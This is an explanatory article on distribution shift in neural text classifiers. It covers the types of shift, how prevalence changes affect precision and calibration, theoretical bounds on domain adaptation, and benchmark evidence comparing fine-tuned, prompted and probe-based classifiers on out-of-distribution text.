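# Distribution Shift and the Robustness of Neural Text Classifiers

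## What is a text classifier, and what counts as a shift in its inputs?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. For example, a spam filter labels email, a moderation system labels comments "toxic" or "harmless", and a sentiment classifier labels reviews "positive" or "negative". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its millions or billions of numerical parameters until its output matches the labels that people gave to a set of examples. They then measure its accuracy on other examples from the same collection.

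That measurement holds for text that resembles the collection. In use, a classifier often receives text from another website, a later year or other speakers, and its accuracy on that text can be much lower. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution of texts and labels in training and the one in use. Text from the training distribution is *in-distribution* (ID), and text from any other distribution is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

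### From text to label

A network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each. The layers of the network then update every token's vector in light of the others, so that "bank" ends up with one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". For classification a single vector $h$ has to stand for the whole text. It can be the vector of one designated token or an average over all of them. A linear map turns $h$ into one score per label, the *logit* $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

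$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels, the classifier can instead compute one score $z$ and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The system returns the most probable label, or flags the text if the probability passes a threshold its operator chose.

Three kinds of classifier fit this scheme in different ways. A *fine-tuned classifier* starts from a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict words in a very large body of text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses the standard method for the BERT family, which are fairly small models that turn text into vectors but don't generate text. This method attaches a linear layer to the vector of a special summary token, then trains the whole network on labelled examples. On four English benchmarks of sentiment and topic, these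 classifiers matched and often beat two much larger models prompted with instructions (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded), with cost and delay one to two orders of magnitude lower.

A *prompted classifier* is a model that classifies text by following instructions, with no change to its parameters. The operator writes a prompt that names the labels, sometimes with a few examples, then appends the text and reads the model's answer. Getting a probability takes an extra step. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave the model two possible continuations, one rating the text as high-stakes and one as low-stakes, and applied a softmax to their log-likelihoods. Many commercial interfaces do not allow this. They typically return only the answer or, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, a stand-in for likelihood that is not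 comparable across model versions.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the activations (the internal vectors) of a language model already running for some other purpose. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest design takes the vector $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens at a middle layer, scores it against a learned vector $w$, and averages:

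$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j, \qquad \text{flag the text if } \sigma(f+b) > \tau$$

Other designs weight some tokens more than others, or use only the last one, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did to detect malicious prompts. The language model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that probes used about six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that detected high-stakes conversations about equally well.

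### What training assumes

Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss on one example, usually $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The developer wants a low expected loss over the whole distribution $P$ of texts and labels, but nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore minimizes the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

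$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) \quad \text{in place of} \quad R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes as the standard way to train language-processing models. The substitution is sound if there are enough examples and if both they and the texts the classifier meets in use are independent draws from $P$. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this second condition the IID assumption (independent and identically distributed) and note that most of machine learning rests on it. If the texts met in use come from another distribution $Q$, a held-out sample from $P$ still gives a good estimate of the loss under $P$, but the relevant loss is the one under $Q$.

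A prompted classifier has no training set of this sort, but whoever wrote the prompt and set the threshold tried them on some sample of texts. As with a trained classifier, the accuracy measured on that sample may not hold for different texts.

Because the training loss is an average over examples, a population that supplies 1% of the examples contributes only about 1% of the terms, and the network can do badly on it with little increase in the loss. Using any feature that predicts the label in $P$ also lowers the loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with the task (a spurious correlation).

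### Kinds of shift

"The distribution changed" is too loose a description to be of much use. It covers the case where every label flips, as Michel observes, and no classifier could or should survive that. The usual approach is to factor the joint distribution in its two possible ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and let one factor change while the other stays put. Subpopulation shift needs a different decomposition, into a weighted mixture of $K$ populations.

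| Type | Training | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ | $Q(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ | A sentiment classifier for film reviews meets tweets |
| Label shift | $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$ | $Q(y)\,P(x \mid y)$ | Toxic comments are half of the training set and 1% of real traffic |
| Concept shift | $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$ | A story counts as "local news" in one city and not in another |
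| Subpopulation shift | $\sum_k \alpha_k P_k(x,y)$ | $\sum_k \beta_k P_k(x,y)$ | One dialect goes from 5% of comments to 40% |

When people speak of a new source, they mostly mean covariate shift, in which the texts change but the correct label for each text does not. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates the semantic features of a text, which bear on the label, from background features such as syntax and writing style, and notes that a change of genre can alter both. A change in length alone is enough to cause a shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, though a request for attack code is just as harmful in the middle of a long document. Edits made deliberately to evade a filter are also covariate shift. A classifier can fail on shifted texts even though their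 correct labels are unchanged, because training constrains the network's output only around the texts in the training set. Elsewhere, the output is whatever the fitted parameters happen to produce.

Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change", among other names. The direction of causation determines whether label shift or covariate shift is the more natural assumption. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label. Michel associates label shift with the reverse case, where the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms. Text classification includes both cases. A moderator reads a comment before deciding how to label it, so the comment causes the label. In a clinical note, the illness causes the words, and a flu season raises the number of flu notes without much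 changing how doctors describe flu.

The local-news example of concept shift comes from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). Michel gives a harder example from toxicity detection, involving slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The same sentence can be an attack or a friendly greeting depending on who wrote it, and the text often doesn't show who did.

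That missing speaker is one reason why real shifts in text seldom stay within one row of the table. If $s$ is the speaker's community, the classifier can at best estimate

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s \mid x).$$

Suppose a sentence with a reclaimed slur is toxic when an outsider writes it and harmless when an insider does. Given only the text, the correct probability of "toxic" is 0.8 on a forum where outsiders write 80% of such sentences, and 0.2 on one where they write 20%. The standard for what counts as toxic is the same on both forums, but the correct probability for the same text differs because the mix of speakers differs.

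One type of shift can also produce others. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)/P(x)$, so a change in prevalence $P(y)$ alone, with $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, generally alters both the distribution of texts and the probability of the label given the text. In practice, several things also tend to change at once. When a toxicity classifier is moved from a newspaper's comment pages to a gaming forum, the vocabulary, the share of toxic posts, the house rules and the users all change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes most real-world shifts as compound.

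An experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how hard it is to classify an actual shift. It trained probes on four models, and a classifier based only on words, to separate harmful from benign prompts in a test set called XSTest, then tried them on OR-Bench, a set by other authors. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one (0.5 is guessing). The probes' AUCs fell from 0.878–0.931 to 0.669–0.840, and the word-based classifier's fell from 0.728 to 0.640. The benign prompts in OR-Bench were constructed differently, so $P(x \mid y)$ changed, which rules out pure label shift. The scores can't show whether the two teams also distinguished harmful from benign prompts in the same way.

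### Prevalence: a worked example

A change only in how common each label is can make a classifier useless for its purpose, even though it looks like the mildest shift in the table. Suppose we run a classifier that catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones on 10,000 comments.

| | 50% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
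| Harmless comments flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.95% |

With $r$ for the share of toxic comments caught, $f$ for the share of harmless ones flagged and $\pi$ for the prevalence, precision is $r\pi / (r\pi + f(1-\pi))$. The classifier is the same in both columns. At 1%, more than five flags in six are mistakes, because there are 99 harmless comments for each toxic one and 5% of 99 is a lot more than 90% of 1. Accuracy meanwhile goes *up*, since the classifier is slightly better on harmless comments and there are now more of them. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

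McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. About 98% of the probe's flags would be right on a balanced sample. With the same detection and false-positive rates, that share would fall to about 30% if one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, and to about 4% if one in a thousand were. They conclude that such a probe should not act alone where false alarms reach users, and propose using it as a first filter before a check that takes more compute.

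A change in prevalence can make a classifier's stated probabilities wrong, as well as its precision. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.9 have the label. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated both before and after a change in prevalence. On the balanced sample, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the correct odds for the same score are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

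The repair is exact if only the prevalence changed and the operator knows the new value. The share of comments flagged can't be used as that value, because the classifier above flags 5.85% of comments when 1% are toxic. Correcting that share for the known error rates gives the right prevalence, since $(5.85-5)/(90-5) = 0.01$. But the correction assumes that the classifier still flags 90% of toxic comments and 5% of non-toxic ones in the new text, which holds if $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. González and colleagues tested methods for estimating prevalence under several simulated kinds of shift. Many that worked under label shift failed under other kinds, and none worked under all of them.

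### What theory can guarantee

How badly can a classifier do on a new distribution, given what its developer can measure beforehand? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source $S$ and the one met in use the target $T$; one of their examples is a spam filter built on current users' mail and then applied to a new user. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the error rates of a classifier $h$ on source and target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

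$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

A classifier's error on target text is at most its error on source text, plus a measure of how far apart the source and target text are, plus the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on source text and how often on target text.

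To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. The error rate of $h$ on the target is at most the error rate of $h^*$ there plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

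The developer can measure source error on held-out labelled text and estimate the divergence using only unlabelled text from the source and target. A common way to approximate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If its error rate is $e$, the "proxy A-distance" that Michel describes is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate on the target, which the developer cannot measure without target labels.

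*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which making source and target inputs look alike ruins a classifier. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two sets look alike, as many adaptation methods try to do. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the divergence between them is zero. But label 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input. The transformation has raised $\lambda$,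 the lowest total error a single classifier can achieve on the two sets, from 0 to 1, and no amount of unlabelled data would have revealed the increase.

Better algorithms can't get around this. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: that source and target inputs are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the shift is a pure covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two guarantee nothing for any algorithm that lacks labelled target examples. The popular remedy of reweighting the training examples to resemble the target doesn't solve the problem either, because two tasks can look identical in the available data while reweighting greatly helps on one and does serious damage on the other.

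So no guarantee is possible without assumptions about the target, and the assumption that some classifier suits both source and target concerns labels that the developer doesn't have. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that classifiers usually fail on new text. Ben-David and colleagues expected $\lambda$ to be small for many language tasks because whether a passage is positive or negative depends largely on general properties of the language, which vary little between kinds of document. That is plausible for film and book reviews but much less so for reclaimed slurs. Checking whether $\lambda$ is small for a particular pair of sources requires labelled text from both.

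## How much accuracy is lost on text from a new source, and do better models lose less?

Researchers measure the loss in accuracy by training a classifier on one labelled dataset and testing it on others that use the same labels. The measured loss depends heavily on which test datasets they choose. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with about 740 million parameters, on 30,000 Amazon product reviews labelled negative, neutral or positive. They tested it on held-out Amazon reviews and on six other sentiment datasets.

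| Test set | Kind of text | Average length (words) | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 130 | 86 | 95.6% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 37 | 92.7% |
| Yelp | Yelp reviews | 132 | 49 | 89.3% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 34 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 25 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent | Sentences picked or written to be hard | 14 | 57 | 47.4% |

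To measure the similarity between two datasets, they used a separate model to turn every text into a vector, averaged the vectors of each dataset, and multiplied the cosine between the two averages by 100.

The same classifier was more accurate on film reviews than on the product reviews it was trained on, and got half of the tweets wrong. IMDb and DSC contain no neutral reviews, which probably makes them easier and may be why the classifier did better on them than on Amazon. Similarity of content predicts the loss poorly. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet accuracy on it is 45 points lower. Length separates the easy sets from the hard ones much better, but it may not be the cause, since one of the three short sets consists of tweets and another includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier.

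### How the choice of test sets decides the answer

Yuan and colleagues ran these tests to build BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training set and three test sets from other sources. They wanted large and varied training sets, and a benchmark that would stay hard as models improved. For the test sets, they allowed at most one per source, discarded candidates too similar to the training set (with exceptions for some sets deliberately derived from it), and then preferred those on which accuracy fell most. Earlier work had often trained on SST and tested on IMDb, or the reverse, which involved little shift because both consist of film reviews and have a similarity of 85.

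The sentiment benchmark includes SST, SemEval and DynaSent, on which T5-large averages 57.5%, 33 points below its Amazon score. On the three candidate datasets that were left out, T5-large averages 92.5%, slightly above its Amazon score, so a benchmark made of those three would have shown no average loss.

The other classification tasks show the same pattern, though less strongly. T5-large trained on Civil Comments, a collection of public online comments labelled for toxicity, scored 87.2% on that dataset, but averaged 63.4% on the three other test sets included in BOSS and 79.0% on the four left out. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier reads two passages and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on MNLI, a large and varied NLI dataset, scored 89.4% on MNLI, 45.5% on the other sets included in BOSS and 76.0% on those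 left out. BOSS therefore shows how large the loss can be on existing datasets, and its averages shouldn't be read as the loss to expect from a typical new source.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, and for each one assembled other datasets with compatible labels. Many of these datasets were well known, and they were not selected for producing large drops. The scores of the fine-tuned models fell by an average of 20% relative to the original scores. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a relative loss of 16%.

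The losses behind that average vary widely by task. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large fell from 97.3% to 94.7%. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it fell from 74.3 to 37.9, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The original grammar test used sentences from the task's own dataset, and the new one used questions from a high-school English exam.

A drop like this may occur partly because the classifier fails to carry over what it learned, partly because the new texts are harder for anyone to label, and partly because their annotators drew the line between labels differently. Yang and colleagues tested people to help separate these causes. Annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each new one. Their average score fell from 87.1 to 80.1, a relative loss of about 8%. That is half the best model's loss, though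 the ratio is rough because the human scores for three of the eight tasks were provisional. This suggests that a good part of a measured drop would occur even with a careful human reader.

Yuan and colleagues prompted some models instead of fine-tuning them. With a few Amazon examples in the prompt, the best of these reached 69% accuracy on the SemEval tweets and 77% on DynaSent. So at least 19 points of T5-large's loss on SemEval and 30 points of its loss on DynaSent were avoidable.

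### Accuracy on the line

The bound in the previous section limits how far a classifier's accuracy on its own source can differ from its accuracy elsewhere, but it doesn't imply that models with higher accuracy on their own source also do better elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter relation than the bound requires for image classifiers. They trained more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%.

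The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, usually well below the diagonal of equal accuracy. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variance across 219 models tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and on a new test set that other researchers had collected by the same procedure. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

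If such a line holds, choosing a model is easy: take the one with the best ID accuracy. It also makes claims about robustness harder to establish. A new training method may raise OOD accuracy only because it raises ID accuracy, and a better model of any kind would have achieved the same. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

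$$\rho = a_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(a_{\text{ID}}), \qquad \beta(a) = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + b\right),$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the line to a set of ordinary models.

Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$. Then moving to the new source divides the odds of a right answer by three. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. One with 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 6.3 to 1, or 86.4%.

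| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Loss | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 75.0% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 10 | 75.0% | +5.0 |
| C | 95% | 85% | 10 | 86.4% | −1.4 |

B and C both lose 10 points, but B does better on the new source than its in-distribution accuracy predicts, while C does slightly worse. B's result suggests that something about its training helps with the shift. C is still the better choice for an operator who only cares about accuracy on the new source.

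ID and OOD accuracy don't always fall on a line, even for images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the shift is to a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (guessing) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Pretraining on a broader set of images sometimes left models on the same line and sometimes moved them to a different one.

### Does the line hold for text?

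Better models often lose less accuracy on text from a new source, but there are important exceptions. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of trainable parameters, then plotted out-of-distribution (OOD) scores against in-distribution (ID) scores for every pair of datasets in BOSS. They used linear axes and removed outliers by hand to make the trends clearer, so the fits look cleaner than the raw results. They sorted the plots into three patterns.

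In sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and most tests of toxicity detection, OOD accuracy rose roughly linearly with ID accuracy, but by less than one point for each extra point. Better models therefore lost more accuracy between ID and OOD text, though their OOD accuracy was still higher.

In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with ID scores at first, then much faster once ID scores passed a certain level. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learned spurious correlations in the training set and the general task later.

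In NLI, OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered as ID accuracy rose, forming a V. The paper highlights the shift from MNLI to ANLI, whose second passages people wrote to try to fool a model. It attributes the fall to a distracting task, such as checking whether the two passages share words, which a middling model learns well and a stronger one learns to ignore. That may be right, but OOD accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% across the whole V, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The two other NLI shifts show the V over a wider range and are better evidence for it.

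One pair of datasets fit none of the three patterns. As classifiers got better on Civil Comments, they got worse on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments texts. The two sets have a similarity of 95, so the measure of semantic distance did not predict the drop. Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious correlations that raise ID accuracy but no longer hold after the edits.

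Their own results suggest that some of it may be due to toxic comments being much more common in AdvCivil than in the Civil Comments test set. Two models that they prompted got nearly opposite scores. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These are the scores to expect if T0-3B labeled almost everything toxic, LLaMA-7B labeled almost nothing toxic, and about 10% of the Civil Comments test set but 80% of AdvCivil were toxic. With such a difference in prevalence, any classifier that becomes less likely to flag comments gains accuracy on Civil Comments and loses it on AdvCivil, whatever features it uses. By the same reasoning, T5-large's 63.8% on Implicit Hate, a set of tweets, may be hardly better than never flagging anything, since LLaMA-7B scored 63.6% there.

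Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced a reversal in a controlled experiment with images. They created a spurious correlation between object and region in satellite photographs, randomly corrupted many of the training labels, and trained more than 400 models to recognize the objects. Among models trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on the noisy labels stopped before the models had memorized them.

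The mechanism is easy to see in a linear classifier. Let $w$ be its weights, and let the shift add $\delta$ to an input $x$, changing only features that are irrelevant to the task. The new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{irrelevant}} w_i\,\delta_i .$$

A classifier can't fit a wrong label using the relevant features, so to memorize one it must put weight on irrelevant features. Those weights may do little harm on ID text or images, but their combined effect can grow large once the irrelevant features shift. More data doesn't fix this, because at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the synthetic experiments, OOD accuracy fell as the training set grew, even while ID accuracy rose.

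How much this matters for text classifiers depends on how long they are trained. In Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, fine-tuned encoders (the BERT family) usually reached their best validation score within the first pass through the data. A network whose training stops there has probably not memorized many wrong labels. Memorization is a greater risk in long training on noisy annotations.

### Size and pretraining

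In the averages published by Yang and colleagues for 19 fine-tuned models, a straight-line fit on ordinary axes accounts for about 93% of the variance in OOD scores. Each extra ID point goes with about 1.2 extra OOD points, so better models do lose less here. BOSS found the opposite for sentiment, which again shows how much the result depends on the test sets. The last column below gives each model's distance from the fitted line, a simple version of effective robustness.

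| Model | Parameters (millions) | ID score | OOD score | Relative loss | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 61 | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6% | +2.6 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.7 | 72.8 | 17.0% | +1.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 109 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 21.1% | −1.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% | +1.2 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0% | −0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% | −0.2 |
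| GPT-2-large | 774 | 83.6 | 66.5 | 20.5% | −0.2 |

All 19 models lie within 3 points of the line, so ID scores predict most of the difference in OOD scores between fine-tuned models, and robustness as a separate quality explains little of it. T5-small is farthest above the line but still has one of the lower OOD scores in the table.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model affects the loss more than its size does. T5 fits this conclusion, with relative losses between 17.0% and 18.6% over a twelvefold range of sizes. But ELECTRA's base version loses 21.1% and its large version 16.3%, a gap as wide as the one between the best and worst of the large models. "Type" also includes how a model was pretrained. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer on far more text. RoBERTa-large scores 4.6 points higher than BERT-large on ID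 text and 5.8 points higher on OOD text, which suggests that pretraining explains the difference.

BOSS compares T5-large with T5-3B, which has about four times as many parameters. When both were trained on the same Amazon reviews, T5-3B scored 4 points higher on DynaSent, only 1 point higher on the tweets in SemEval, and 1 point lower on SST, and it was no better on Amazon itself. In NLI, it scored only 1 point higher on MNLI, the ID dataset, but 10 points higher on ANLI and 8 on ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts. A larger model can therefore do better on OOD text even when its ID score barely improves.

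### Fine-tuned or prompted?

A fine-tuned classifier has adapted to one source, while a prompted one has seen at most a few examples from it. We would therefore expect the fine-tuned classifier to do better on that source and the prompted one to lose less accuracy on others. Yuan and colleagues found roughly this when they compared fine-tuned T5 models with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The prompts included a few examples from the training source, a technique called *in-context learning*.

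| | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | MNLI (ID) | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 84.6 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 | 68.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |

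The fine-tuned models scored higher on both training sources, but the prompted ones did better on most of the others, by as much as 30 points on DynaSent. WANLI is an exception, and training on MNLI may have helped more there because WANLI's examples come from a language model that imitated challenging patterns in MNLI.

But the comparison is biased against the fine-tuned T5-large. Yuan and colleagues chose test sets partly because this model did badly on them, so almost any other kind of model would look good in comparison. On the sentiment sets they left out, T5-large scored between 89% and 96%, so no prompted model could have beaten it by 30 points. DynaSent and ANLI add to the bias because their makers deliberately collected examples that existing trained models got wrong.

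On GLUE-X, by contrast, where nobody had selected for such failures, fine-tuned ELECTRA-large did better than GPT-3.5. ELECTRA-large averaged 74.6 on the new sources, while GPT-3.5, given one example per label, averaged 66.9 and was ahead only on sentiment. GPT-3.5 lost less from its score on the original GLUE tasks, 11.5 points against 14.6 for ELECTRA-large, because it started lower. Yang and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because they fine-tuned the other models but only gave GPT-3.5 instructions.

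A prompted model's loss from Amazon to tweets is also hard to interpret because the model wasn't trained specifically on Amazon reviews, whereas T5 was. Shi and colleagues showed how this kind of mismatch can affect results, using image models. They trained one group on ImageNet and another on captioned photographs from the YFCC dataset, then tested both on a third dataset. When they plotted accuracy on the third dataset against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. When they plotted it against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. A model tends to score low on an "ID" test that doesn't match its training, so the line predicts a low OOD score, which the model exceeds.

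One remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, one for each training source. In a comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, this reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same objection applies to gpt-3.5-turbo, which appears much more robust than T5 in BOSS because it scored lower on Amazon and far higher on DynaSent. Its higher accuracy on DynaSent is real, but nobody has the baseline needed to show that it reflects extra robustness.

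Newer studies mostly compare the accuracy of different kinds of classifier on a given source, and fine-tuned encoders are still the most accurate on some tasks. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned encoders with nine models prompted without examples, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. The average ranks out of 10 were 2.3 for GPT-5, 2.4 for GPT-4o, 3.2 for the fine-tuned encoders and 3.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

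The results behind these averages differ by task. On the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, all but the two weakest prompted models matched or beat the encoder. On news topics, policy topics and genres of web text, the encoders beat most of the prompted models. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues point out that "positive" and "negative" mean about the same to everybody, while the topic and genre labels follow specific written guidelines, which training examples convey better than general knowledge does.

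Valdes Gonzalez's results fit this account. On news topics, his best encoder scored 94.6 (on a measure similar to accuracy), against 91.4 for the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On long film reviews, Claude led 96.5 to 94.8. Adding examples to the prompt didn't close the gap on news topics. It raised GPT-4o's score by under 2 points and slightly lowered Claude's. All of these tests were in-distribution for the encoders, so they show the encoders' best case. Both studies also used prompted models that newer general models have since replaced.

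The genre results include some actual shift. The genre encoder was trained on English and Slovenian, and it clearly beat the prompted models on the South Slavic test sets, which include Croatian and Macedonian. Those sets have only 80 texts per language and exclude more ambiguous texts, which may have favoured the encoder. On the English set, a random sample of web pages, it had no such advantage. Still, a fine-tuned encoder seems able to handle a change of language if the labelling guidelines stay the same. But an encoder that has learned one newspaper's topic scheme will apply it to the next newspaper too, and will be wrong wherever the two schemes differ. A prompted classifier can be given the new scheme in a paragraph of instructions.

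### Is any public test set still out of distribution?

Nobody outside the developer can say which texts are new to a model trained on a large part of the web. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that both of its OOD benchmarks are out of distribution for every model tested. Yang and colleagues advise caution with their GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results because the GLUE-X datasets may have been in the training text. Yuan and colleagues raise the same concern about BOSS.

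A model's training data can make its test score misleading in two ways. If the model has seen the test examples with their labels, its score partly reflects memory and overstates how well it would do on fresh text from the same source. The model may also have seen a great deal of similar text, such as millions of other tweets. Its score is then a fair estimate for tweets, but because tweets are not new to it, the score doesn't measure how well it would do on a source that is.

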